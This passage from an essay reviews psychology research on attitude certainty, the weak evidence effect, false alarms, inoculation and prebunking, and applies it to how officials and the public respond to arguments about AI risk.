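Psychologists at Iowa State University repeated the labelling procedure with other topics in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023). In their first experiment, 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read three arguments against the tests, which the experimenters had described as either the strongest or the weakest available. After the students wrote down their thoughts, a computer told some that they had refuted the message very well and others that they had given a great deal of support to their own opinion (bolstering). Among students told they had refuted the message, certainty averaged 7.0 after the "strong" arguments and 6.12 after the "weak" ones (*d* = 0.53). Among those told they had bolstered their opinion, the label made no difference to certainty.

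The second experiment, with 287 students and a proposal for compulsory university service, showed the same pattern, with averages of 6.93 and 6.38. The published effect size is again 0.53, but the averages and standard deviations in the same table imply about 0.34. Neither experiment included a group that read no message, so the gap could mean that resisting a strong attack raises certainty, that resisting a weak one lowers it, or both. In both experiments, the students who thought they had bolstered their opinion averaged about 6.6, roughly midway between the other two groups, as one would expect if both were happening.

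Many people respond to a warning about AI by listing the diseases it might cure, without addressing the warning. If they see themselves as bolstering their own view rather than refuting the warning, their certainty should depend little on how good the warning was.

Vitriol, Lavine and Borgida, in *Meta-Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion*, tested the theory during the 2012 American presidential election. They questioned 295 students in September, again in the weeks before the vote, and again just after it. In the second round, each student read an online message attacking either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, so some read an attack on the candidate they preferred. Students who knew and cared little about politics wrote fewer counterarguments and became less sure of their choice, while those who knew and cared more argued back and stayed as sure as before. Students whose certainty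 fell were also less likely to vote for the candidate they had named in September.

The engaged students did not become more certain, although hardening should show up in them. Vitriol and colleagues had expected this because such people already have strong opinions, with little room to strengthen them. The same may be true of an official who has publicly dismissed AI risk for years. The evidence that engagement made a difference is weak, since they used a one-tailed test and the interval around their estimate includes zero. They also did not vary how strong or expert the attacks seemed, so the election study cannot show whether a weak attack hardens people less than a strong one.

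The experiments suggest that people who argue back successfully against what they believe is a good case often become surer of their view, by perhaps a third to a half of a standard deviation, while people who dismiss what they believe is a bad case do not. Almost all the participants were American students, and Tormala and Petty chose a policy that threatened the students' own graduation so that they would think about it carefully. Few people think about AI risk that carefully. Greater certainty also may not always strengthen an attitude. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect the attitude already has, so an official who becomes surer that her feelings about AI are mixed may be no harder to persuade.

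### An anonymous post and a senator

Suppose an engineer who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction comes across an anonymous post announcing that AI will kill everybody by Christmas. The author has no evident expertise, the argument looks poor, and the engineer spends only a few seconds on it. For all three reasons, he should be about as sure of his view afterward as he was before, and no better able to resist a stronger argument a month later. He may well think less of the claim, or of the people who make it, but that would be a different effect from the one in these experiments.

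The exception is when readers believe they have seen the strongest arguments available. Tormala and Petty's students all read the same arguments, but those who believed this became more certain of their views. If a columnist introduces the anonymous post as the best argument the AI safety movement has, a reader who refutes it may conclude that the movement's other arguments are no better. Advocates can cause the same problem by promoting a poor argument as their strongest.

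Suppose that a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, testifies to a Senate committee that AI could escape human control. One doubtful senator has read the briefing, questions the witness closely, and remains unpersuaded. She has thought hard and resisted an acknowledged expert's argument, which she believes is as good as any. If she also thinks she answered it well, she should be more certain than before, and the next witness should have a harder time persuading her, even with new evidence. On this evidence, a respected expert who fails to persuade a listener hardens her more than a crank does, though advocates tend to worry about the cranks on their own side. The expert is also more likely to persuade her, and if she tries to refute him and cannot, she may become a dependable supporter.

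Her opinion of her own performance matters as much as the testimony. If she leaves the hearing feeling that she had no good answer and just refused to change her mind, she should be less certain than when she arrived, even though she votes the same way. Staff who congratulate her on the exchange could prevent that. Her reasons for holding out matter too. If she knows she held out because her party had already taken a position, she has less reason to credit her own judgement, and by Tormala and Petty's reasoning she should come away no more certain that she is right.

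## What listeners infer about the claim and the speaker

An engineer who dismisses a weak argument about AI risk may rate the danger lower afterwards without becoming any surer of his own view. He may conclude that nobody has a better argument, remember that the same people raised an alarm some years ago and nothing happened, or decide that the subject isn't worth more of his time. Any of these can make a later warning fail, and people often mistake them for inoculation.

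In the weak evidence effect, people believe a claim less after hearing a weak argument for it. Researchers dispute the cause, but one explanation is that listeners infer that no better argument exists. In the false-alarm effect, people respond less to a warning because the events that earlier warnings predicted did not happen. A third effect, stopping, occurs when a listener finds the first argument poor, looks no further, and so never hears a better one.

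### The weak evidence effect

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman named the weak evidence effect in *When good evidence goes bad* (2011), which reports five experiments. Brown University (2011), where they worked, described one of the questions. People read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, then estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Those who also read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates, although others who saw only the sentence about the credit judged it a reason to expect more such cars. Fang and Li (2025), in *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty*, describe another question from the same research, about whether Afghanistan would have a stable government in five years. Hearing that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops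 lowered people's estimates.

The effect also appeared when money was at stake. In an online experiment reported in *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011), 98 people chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives in the American elections about a month later. The bet had the higher expected payoff for anyone who put the chance of a Republican win above one in three. People who first read that a Republican candidate in a close Colorado race had won the endorsement of the state's largest newspaper were less likely to take the bet than those who had not. The Republicans won the House in that election, so the bet would have paid $30.

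Fernbach and his colleagues think that people focus on the cause they are given and neglect the others. Someone who hears only the question about electric cars may think of petrol prices and better batteries, while someone who hears about the tax credit thinks about the $250. Other experiments support part of this explanation. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that medical professionals and undergraduates overlooked alternative causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from the effect back to its cause. If the explanation is right, a listener who has just heard one far-fetched story about a rogue machine may judge AI less dangerous than if she had thought about it unprompted, regardless of who told her the story or why.

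The other explanation is that listeners reason about the speaker. People who argue for a claim usually give their best evidence, so weak evidence suggests that they have nothing stronger. Fernbach and his colleagues wrote that their second experiment ruled this out. But in an online discussion of the paper, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, several people argued that it could be rational for listeners to lower their estimates, because they should consider why the speaker chose that evidence. One of them added that a $250 credit is bad news for electric cars, since it shows how little Congress was willing to do. Another replied that this reasoning could mislead people about a scientific study, whose authors may not be arguing for a side.

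### Faint praise

*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to explain how a weak argument for a claim can lower belief in it. Taken alone, evidence that is likelier when a claim is true than when it is false should raise belief in the claim, even if only slightly. But the paper also counts what the speaker leaves out as evidence. In its example, a maths teacher writes a letter of reference for James, a pupil who wants to study mathematics at university, and says only that he is punctual and polite. Punctuality is mildly in James's favour, but a teacher who thought him good at maths would surely have mentioned it.

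In their version, a speaker can affirm a point, deny it or say nothing about it. Let *h* be the claim that James is a good mathematician and *n* the teacher's silence about it. The silence lowers belief in *h* whenever P(*n* | *h*) < P(*n* | not *h*), that is, whenever the teacher would be less likely to keep quiet if James were good at maths than if he weren't. How far belief falls depends on how complete the reader expects the information to be, which Harris and colleagues call epistemic closure. A railway timetable is almost completely closed, so a passenger who doesn't find Oxford on it can conclude that the train won't stop there. A tutor who sees James once a term would probably not mention his maths in either case, so the reader can infer very little from his silence.

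Harris and colleagues tested this on 95 Cardiff undergraduates, who rated from 0 to 100 whether a university should accept James. Some then read that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Ratings fell reliably from an average of about 58 when the comment came from his maths teacher, but did not change reliably when it came from the tutor. Students who first read the teacher's high praise for James's mathematical ability raised their ratings after the comment about punctuality.

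Students explained the drop much as the theory would, for instance by writing "He left out lots of information about his ability". The numerical support is weaker. Students also estimated how likely the referee was to mention James's ability if he had it and if he lacked it. The ratings that Bayes' theorem implied from those estimates correlated at 0.43 with the ratings students gave, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. All but four of the 62 students who had read only the weak comment gave estimates that predicted some drop, so the experiment had few people who could test the opposite prediction. The same psychologists describe the inference in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013) as an implicit argument from ignorance, in which a missing piece of evidence counts against the claim.

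In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins ran a stricter test, using evidence whose strength everyone could see. They had 723 people judge a game with five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant won if the judge decided that the average length was above 5 inches, and the other won if the judge decided it was below. Each contestant could see all the sticks and revealed one.

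Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" reveals a 6-inch stick. A judge who takes this at face value should lean slightly towards "longer". But a judge who assumes that the contestant picked the longest stick learns that none of the others is longer than 6 inches. If all lengths are equally common, the other four average about 3.5 inches, and all five average about 4.

Before the game, Barnett and colleagues asked each person which stick a contestant would choose to show. About two-thirds expected the strongest. After these people saw a weak stick, their belief in the contestant's side averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The remaining third, who expected contestants to hold something back, averaged 50.1. The researchers did not assign these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they thought. A statistical model based on expectations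 about the speaker also fitted the answers, but only slightly better than models without them.

Barnett and colleagues point out that both explanations could be true. If listeners are reasoning about the speaker, the drop in belief should be largest when they think the speaker knows the subject, wants to persuade them and is giving the best evidence available. An expert witness at a hearing fits this description much better than an anonymous post does. A weak argument from such a witness can lower belief in this way even if listeners think of no counterarguments.

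Selective publication can have the same effect without an advocate. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) argues mathematically that weak evidence can lower a perfectly rational observer's belief in a claim, even when the only bias is in which results researchers report. As the title suggests, a reader may wonder why only a weak experiment has appeared if a stronger one would have been easy. An advocate who relies on analogies when a cheap laboratory test would settle the point invites the same suspicion.

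Harris and colleagues' last result suggests that advocates should start with their strongest argument, since a weak argument did no harm when it came after a strong one. But *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* describes many studies in which adding weak supporting evidence to strong evidence reduced belief, as if people averaged the two instead of adding them. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues found in *The lady doth protest too much!* that when speakers gave reasons that seemed unnecessary, listeners inferred that the speakers had expected disagreement. This seemed to make the extra reasons less persuasive, though the researchers want further experiments before they draw a firm conclusion.

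### A worked example

In an illustrative example, an official puts the chance that AI poses a serious risk at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. She hears a weak argument for the risk and assumes it is the best available. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the best argument would be this weak if the risk were serious, and a 0.8 chance if it were not. Hearing the argument therefore multiplies her odds by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, which lowers her estimate to 4 per cent.

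Some years later she sees new evidence that is ten times as likely if the risk is serious as if it is not. This multiplies her odds by 10 and raises her belief to 29 per cent. If she had never heard the early argument, the same evidence would have raised her belief from 10 per cent to 53 per cent.

Suppose instead that the early argument inoculated her. Her belief stays at 10 per cent, but the later evidence counts for less. In the replication by Fransen and colleagues, inoculated students lost about 63 per cent as much belief as untreated ones. If resistance reduces the logarithm of the evidence's weight in the same proportion, the factor of 10 becomes 10^0.63, or about 4.3, and her belief rises to 32 per cent. Nobody has shown that a result on a 15-point scale carries over to odds in this way, but the calculation gives a rough idea of the size of the effect.

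| What happened earlier | Belief before the later evidence | After the later evidence | After a second, equally strong piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| She heard no early argument | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| She took a weak argument to be the best available | 4% | 29% | 81% |
| The early argument inoculated her | 10% | 32% | 67% |

After one piece of later evidence, the two damaged beliefs are almost equal, so a survey taken then could not distinguish them. They differ again after a second piece, because resistance weakens the effect of every new piece of evidence, while the inference lowered her belief only once.

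The two also need different remedies. Suppose she learns that the campaigner left out a much stronger technical argument. She no longer has reason to treat the weak argument as the best available, so her belief should return to 10 per cent, and the later evidence should then raise it to 53 per cent. The same news doesn't help the inoculated official. Her objection and her readiness to use it never depended on what the campaigner left out, so she still ends at 32 per cent.

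If the official realises that the later evidence was available all along, she will also see that her earlier inference was wrong. The 29 per cent figure leaves out this correction, so a careful listener could end anywhere between 29 and 53 per cent. Real people may not correct themselves so carefully, and some will keep the low opinion after forgetting why they formed it.

A premature argument is a special case because the stronger evidence doesn't exist yet when the advocate speaks. If the official had understood this, she would have expected even the best argument to be weak, whether or not the risk was serious. She would then have put both probabilities at about 0.8, and her belief would have stayed at 10 per cent. An advocate can guard against this mistake by explaining why the evidence isn't available yet and what it would look like, which is much easier than removing resistance afterwards.

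### Warnings that came to nothing

The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue them often and people soon learn whether the storm arrived. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas of the United States. They calculated each area's false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. After controlling for other influences on casualties, they found more deaths and injuries in areas with higher ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. They could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

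Other researchers have looked at people's responses directly and found a weaker pattern, or none. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 led to evacuations in places the storms missed. The false alarms had little effect on residents' later decisions about whether to leave. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no relation between a county's false-alarm ratio and whether residents took shelter. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, also found that people misjudged the local ratio, but people in counties with more false alarms took shelter less often.

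In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that sometimes raised false alarms. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not reliably change how often they followed the advice or how well they decided. Giving them the probability of freezing improved both. This suggests that forecasters may gain more from stating how likely a danger is than from issuing slightly fewer warnings.

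These studies suggest that false alarms reduce people's response in some settings, but less consistently than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. The effect could well be larger for an unprecedented danger, because people who live with tornadoes have seen the damage and know that some warnings come true, while people who hear about human extinction can judge only by warnings that have not come true. On the other hand, a tornado warning expires within the hour, but a warning about AI without a date stays open, so anyone who calls it a false alarm is making a judgement about the future.

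During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers studied what happens when experts state warnings and reassurances too confidently. *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in epidemic models raised support for the science at first, but later reversals in the projections could reduce that gain or turn it into a loss. In an online trial by Batteux and colleagues (2022), British adults read an announcement about a vaccine that expressed either certainty or uncertainty, then learned that the vaccine worked less well than announced. Those who had read the certain version lost more of their enthusiasm for the vaccine. Both studies took place over minutes or days, so they are poor evidence about grudges that last for years, but they do show why advocates are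 tempted by overconfidence, which can win support before anyone can check the claim.

### Dated and conditional forecasts

It can be reasonable to trust a person less after a failed warning, and how much less depends on how confident the warning was. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to have real insight or to be describing an imaginary danger. The forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of a catastrophe by a certain year, and none happens. This outcome had a 10 per cent chance if he had insight and was certain if the danger was imaginary, so the listener should now put the chance that he has insight at 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9 per cent. If he had given a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the figure would be 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47 per cent, only slightly below the original 50. Listeners who distrust both forecasters equally are making a mistake, though speakers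 encourage it when they leave out the probability.

A listener can also discount a warner and still have good reason to act on the warning. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so a resident might reasonably put the chance of a tornado at one in four and still go down to the basement, because an hour there is a minor inconvenience compared with being caught upstairs. One person's failure is also only weak evidence against others who reached the same conclusion independently. And if people prevented the harm by acting on a warning, the fact that it never happened is no evidence that the warner was wrong.

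Whether a year without a catastrophe disproves a forecast also depends on the forecast's form. A dated forecast, for example that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2028, is wrong if none has happened by the end of that year. A conditional forecast might say that a catastrophe is likely if developers build systems that can evade human control before they know how to prevent it. This forecast fails only if the condition is met and no catastrophe follows, so a 2028 without a catastrophe doesn't refute it if nobody has built such systems.

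A conditional forecast suits a speaker who is sure of the mechanism but unsure of the timing. However, nobody may be able to check it for decades, and a speaker who never explains how to recognise the condition can never be shown to be wrong. Listeners may notice this and reasonably give the claim little weight. The speaker can help by naming an observable sign that the condition is close and giving a rough probability that it will be met by a given date. Listeners can then track how the forecast is doing without mistaking the date for the whole claim.

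A claim can also change form before it reaches the audience. A journalist with one line for a forecast will tend to report the catastrophe without the condition, and readers will assume a date, probably a soon one. If that date passes without a catastrophe, a speaker who carefully avoided giving a date may still be embarrassed by a failed forecast. Dates that the speaker volunteers do more damage, because an opponent can quote them accurately.

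### Listeners who look no further

People can stop listening to arguments for a claim without changing their beliefs. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a model from the economist Philip Trammell's blog. In the model, a person who comes across an unusual claim decides whether to hear a first round of arguments for it. How compelling these seem depends on their true strength plus random error. If they seem good enough, the person raises objections and hears a second round in reply, and so on. If not, the person drops out.

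Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of the people who reach each round find it good enough to continue. After five rounds, about 17 per cent of the original audience remains (0.7⁵). Nearly everybody who has heard the whole case accepts it, but their agreement is weak evidence for the claim, because the later arguments reached only people whom the earlier ones had persuaded. Trammell notes that believers face a further illusion because the sceptics left at different rounds. Whichever objection a particular sceptic gives, most people who heard the reply think that she was wrong about it.

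A poor first argument makes more people stop listening early, including some whom a later argument would have persuaded. It may also affect who stays. A commenter on Noosphere89's post compared this to email fraud, in which an implausible opening drives away sceptics and leaves only those likely to pay. A movement with a weak first argument would then hear fewer objections to its later ones, and might mistake the silence for agreement. It would also lose the people best able to explain what was wrong with the first argument.

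It is often reasonable to stop listening, since nobody has time to hear out every unusual claim, but a listener can't reasonably count arguments she never heard as ones she has rejected. There are several separate lines of argument for AI risk, so a person who left after an unconvincing one about sudden leaps in machine intelligence has not considered the others. Another participant in the same discussion, who kept reading, said that he came to take AI risk seriously over about four years, partly because he found that the critics didn't address the main points.

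To distinguish people who stopped listening from people who were inoculated, researchers would have to present the later case to people who had turned away from the early one. Those who had merely stopped listening should be as easy to persuade as anyone else, while those who had been inoculated should move less. A legislature can make it harder for officials to stop listening by requiring them to answer a technical report in writing.

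Giving up on the subject can also preserve the weak evidence effect. The official in the worked example would return to her estimate of 10 per cent if she learned that better arguments existed, but she is unlikely to learn this once she has given up.

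## How far resistance spreads and how long it lasts

Resistance to a weak early argument about AI can damage a later case only if it lasts for years and extends to arguments that nobody has yet refuted. Experiments give much stronger evidence that resistance spreads to new arguments than that it lasts for years.

### Arguments that nobody refuted

In 2010 Banas and Rains pooled the results of decades of inoculation experiments. Across 41 comparisons with 10,660 people, inoculated people withstood an attack on their view better than untreated people, by *d* = 0.43. That puts about two-thirds of the inoculated people above the untreated average. Fransen and her team found an advantage of about the same size when they replicated the 1961 experiment. In Banas and Rains's analysis, inoculation beat a supportive defence by only *d* = 0.22 across 19 comparisons. A supportive defence therefore seems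 to give some protection on the mixture of topics that researchers have used, though it gave hardly any for McGuire's truisms.

Banas and Rains also compared attacks that repeat the refuted arguments with attacks that use different ones. Suppose a columnist refutes the claim that a chatbot will soon seize the world's weapons. A later attack could repeat that claim or use an argument the columnist never mentioned, such as that companies can't inspect what their systems have learned. Treatments gave an advantage of 0.49 against repeated arguments and 0.48 against different ones. McGuire had expected refutations to protect people better against the arguments they had already seen answered, but the pooled advantages were nearly the same.

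This is the best evidence for the fourth premise, that a rebuttal works against a different and stronger argument. But it covers only the "different" part, because Banas and Rains separated new arguments from old ones without also separating them by strength. In Tormala and Petty's experiment, students who thought they had resisted weak arguments were as open to a different message as students who had resisted nothing. Resistance may spread easily between arguments of similar quality and still fail against a much better one.

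The amount of threat a treatment aroused did not predict how much resistance it produced, which counts against McGuire's theory, or at least against the way researchers measure threat. In a later experiment, reported in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, a game made players better at recognising misinformation about the pandemic. Their better understanding of persuasion tactics helped to explain the gain, but the threat they felt did not. If threat is unnecessary, people could become resistant to arguments about AI risk without ever feeling unsettled by one.

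### Better judgement or more suspicion

Many recent treatments aim for much wider protection than McGuire's did. Researchers call the approach prebunking, because people learn to recognise false claims before they meet them. In the browser game *Bad News*, players pose as producers of fake news and gain followers by using six techniques, such as emotional language, impersonation and conspiracy theories. The aim is for them to recognise these techniques later in real posts. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported that players rated false headlines as less reliable than a control group did, by *d* = 0.60, although the game had not used those headlines. In another experiment, described in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022), ratings of one set of false headlines fell by 0.20 after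 the game, but ratings of another set did not change (0.03).

Critics of these experiments point out that a lower rating for false headlines can mean two things. A reader might believe eight of ten true headlines and four of ten false ones before playing the game, and only two of the false ones afterward. If she still believes eight of the true ones, she has become better at telling true from false, which psychologists call discrimination. If she now believes only six of the true ones, she has become more suspicious of all headlines without getting better at telling them apart, which psychologists call a shift in response bias. A researcher who looked only at the false headlines would see the same improvement in both cases.

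Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, re-analysed existing experiments to separate better discrimination from general suspicion. They found that the games mostly made players more likely to call any news false. In their re-analysis of the experiment by Basol and colleagues, for example, players showed a shift towards suspicion of 0.47, while their gain in discrimination was 0.09, which could easily be chance.

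Iyengar and colleagues had 1,002 adults from Indian universities rate Indian headlines before and after the game, and discrimination improved by 0.45. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. They measured discrimination as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion did not change reliably either. The experiment was too small to detect an effect much below 0.3, each test contained only two true headlines, and there was no control group, so it is stronger evidence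 against a gain as large as Iyengar's than against a smaller one.

The proponents have replied with a larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) used a method like the critics' on 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They concluded that games and videos both help people tell real news from misinformation, without making them more suspicious in general. Two members of the team, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, helped develop the treatments. In 2023, Lu and colleagues had also found an improvement in discernment when they pooled games with other formats. But Seabrooke and colleagues observe that in the studies both Lu's team and the critics analysed, inoculation appeared to lower trust in real news too.

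Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article about the dispute, thinks the larger analysis should move readers back towards believing that inoculation works. He hesitates because all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. Adding more experiments doesn't remove a flaw they might share, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise as false. He also notes that Hoes and colleagues collected their own data in 2024 and found more suspicion without better discrimination. The difference between laboratories remains unexplained. Where the critics' method does show a gain from the game, it is usually small. Apart from Iyengar's, the reliable gains that Seabrooke and colleagues list range from 0.06 to 0.19. The smallest includes an experiment from *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*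 (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) that added practice with feedback after the game.

If seeing poor arguments refuted teaches an audience to tell them from good ones, a good later case for AI risk loses nothing and may even benefit from the comparison. If it makes the audience suspicious of every warning about AI, the good case suffers too. This second possibility resembles Scott Alexander's broader claim that easy victories over bad ideas make people worse at judging unrelated ones. However, the games train people to look for manipulation in headlines on many subjects, which a rebuttal of one argument about AI does not do. Someone who reads such a rebuttal may well become suspicious of AI warnings but remain as trusting as before about everything else.

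### A month of measurements

Banas and Rains found an advantage for inoculation of 0.42 when the attack came immediately, 0.42 when it came one to 13 days later and 0.35 when it came after 14 days or more. Their abstract describes this as a decay in resistance after two weeks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .49). If delay had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. The figures also come from different experiments, with different topics and messages, so they don't show how resistance changed over time within one group of people.

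*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans. The experiments compared the effects of written, game and video treatments immediately, about nine days and about 29 days afterwards. Some participants also received a booster treatment at about nine days.

The written treatment was about climate change. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming (the correct answer is 97%). Some then read a page that described the consensus and warned them about attempts to deny it. Either immediately or after the delay, everyone read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, then gave a new estimate. Maertens and colleagues questioned separate groups at each delay, because answering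 the questions might help people remember the treatment.

The game was *Bad News*, and some people played a five-minute version nine days later as a booster. The video taught people to notice emotional language used to mislead, and participants then rated how manipulative social media posts were. In the last experiment, Maertens and colleagues tried three boosters: the same video again, a video that only reminded people of the threat, and a video that only reviewed how to spot the technique. The table gives the advantage over a control group as *d*.

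| Treatment | Immediately | About 9 days | About 29 days, no booster | About 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written page on climate | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 (same page again) |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, not reliable | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 (same video), 0.26 (threat), 0.44 (technique) |

The written treatment lost about half its effect in eight days and about three-fifths in 29. The game started out as strong as the written treatment, but by the ninth day its effect had faded so much that it could be chance. This may partly reflect small groups, which averaged 135 people instead of the 220 that Maertens and colleagues had planned. They describe the evidence as weak both for a remaining effect and for no effect. Video produced a much smaller effect that declined by only about a fifth.

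The video result is hard to interpret. Maertens and colleagues write in their discussion that the effects of games and videos lost significance within two weeks, but in their last experiment the video still worked after 29 days without a booster. They suggest one possible reason when they count a quiz about the treatment as a booster. Participants in the last experiment answered questions immediately after the video, which would have given even the group without a booster some practice.

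In 2021, Maertens and three colleagues tracked how long the effect of playing the game *Bad News* lasted. It lasted three months when they tested players at regular intervals, but had faded after two when they left out the tests in between. The first two experiments from 2021 in Seabrooke and colleagues' re-analysis show large shifts towards suspicion and no reliable gain in discrimination, so repeated testing may have preserved mostly suspicion.

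In the 2025 climate experiment, untreated participants lowered their estimate from 84.3 to 79.5 per cent after reading the petition, while treated participants raised theirs from 84.7 to 92.1. A treatment that only created resistance would have kept the estimate near 84.7, so part of its effect must have been direct persuasion about what scientists think. Participants gave no estimate between the treatment and the petition, so the size of that part is unknown. The advantage after 29 days may therefore come partly from people remembering a number.

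Many participants also dropped out, including 48 per cent of those due back after a month in the climate experiment and 47 per cent in the game experiment. Dropout rates were similar across groups, so the comparisons are probably fair. But people who return for a second survey about misinformation may care more about the subject than those who don't. If caring helps people remember, the effects would fade sooner in the general public.

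How quickly resistance fades may also depend on how specific it is. Maertens and colleagues think the climate page's effect lasted longer than the game's because the page answered one particular claim, which readers could easily recognise when they met it again, while players of the game had to recognise a technique in an unfamiliar post. Earlier comparisons fit this, though not perfectly. Banas and Miller found that treatments based on specific facts did better than treatments based on logic, while Basol and colleagues found that a written treatment faded faster than a game when both taught techniques. If specific rebuttals last longest, the resistance most likely to survive until a later case is also the least likely to apply to it. An official could remember for a long time why the world did not end when a particular system came out, and find that this is no help against evidence about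 a different system.

### Why resistance fades

McGuire argued that resistance should last as long as the motivation that a threat arouses. Some of his successors expected resistance to grow for several days, while people thought up further support. Maertens and colleagues found instead that the effects of the written treatment and the game faded most in the first days and more slowly afterwards, which is how people usually forget new material.

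They therefore tested whether resistance depends on remembering the treatment. After the delay, participants took a 12-question test on what they had read, seen or played, and rated how motivated they were to resist misinformation. Across the experiments, memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. The video that reminded people of the threat increased neither memory nor motivation, while the video that reviewed the technique improved memory by *d* = 0.27 compared with no booster. The technique video also left the largest advantage after 29 days, 0.44, compared with 0.23 without a booster.

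The climate experiment fits this explanation less well. Reading the page twice instead of once raised memory test scores by 0.74 but improved people's estimates by only 0.19, which could be due to chance. People can evidently remember much more about a message without becoming much more resistant. The statistical models that support the memory explanation also rely partly on correlations between things Maertens and colleagues measured but did not control. Someone who was interested from the start might both remember the treatment and resist the attack. The memory test was also rough, since answers to its questions were only loosely related. Memory is the best-supported explanation for how long these treatments last, but the experiments do not show that it is the only one.

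If resistance depends mostly on memory, a good reply to an argument about AI protects an official only as long as she remembers it. If she forgets it, she may still feel that the subject is silly, but that is closer to a low opinion of the claim, which the weak evidence effect can also produce, than to inoculation.

### Persuasion fades too

Early arguments for AI risk also lose their direct influence on people's views. Field experiments in politics suggest this can happen quickly. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues had Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign show television advertisements in randomly chosen places and weeks. The advertisements moved voters strongly towards Perry, but most of the effect had disappeared about a week later. The effect of a single warning about AI in a news bulletin is unlikely to last longer unless the viewer keeps coming across the subject.

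A message can become more persuasive with time. In the sleeper effect, people at first discount a message because they distrust its source, then move towards its position weeks later when they no longer connect the two. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on questions such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. In 1951 they reported that an article had much more influence immediately when it was attributed to a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, than when the same article was attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because students who had read the trusted version had moved partway back to their earlier opinions and those who had read the distrusted one had moved towards its position. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland showed that reminding people of the source brought the difference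 back.

The effect needs particular conditions, and researchers doubted for decades whether it was real. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the experiments in 2004 and found that it was strongest when the message itself was persuasive, when people thought about it carefully, and when they learned the reason to distrust it only after reading it. The effect can therefore do less for an advocate whose first argument was weak. A listener who discounts a sound argument about AI only because the campaigner making it is eccentric may find it more convincing in the following weeks, but a poor argument has little persuasive force to regain.

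A rebuttal can benefit in the same way. A reader may discount a reassuring article when she learns that an AI company paid for it, then later remember the reassurance but forget who paid. By contrast, the signers of the 2023 extinction statement were eminent, so whatever their reputations added to their warning is likely to have faded with time, leaving the argument itself. Opponents who remind an audience who made an embarrassing forecast are doing what Kelman and Hovland did. The reminder can make people discount the forecast again long after they stopped thinking about who made it.

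### From weeks to years

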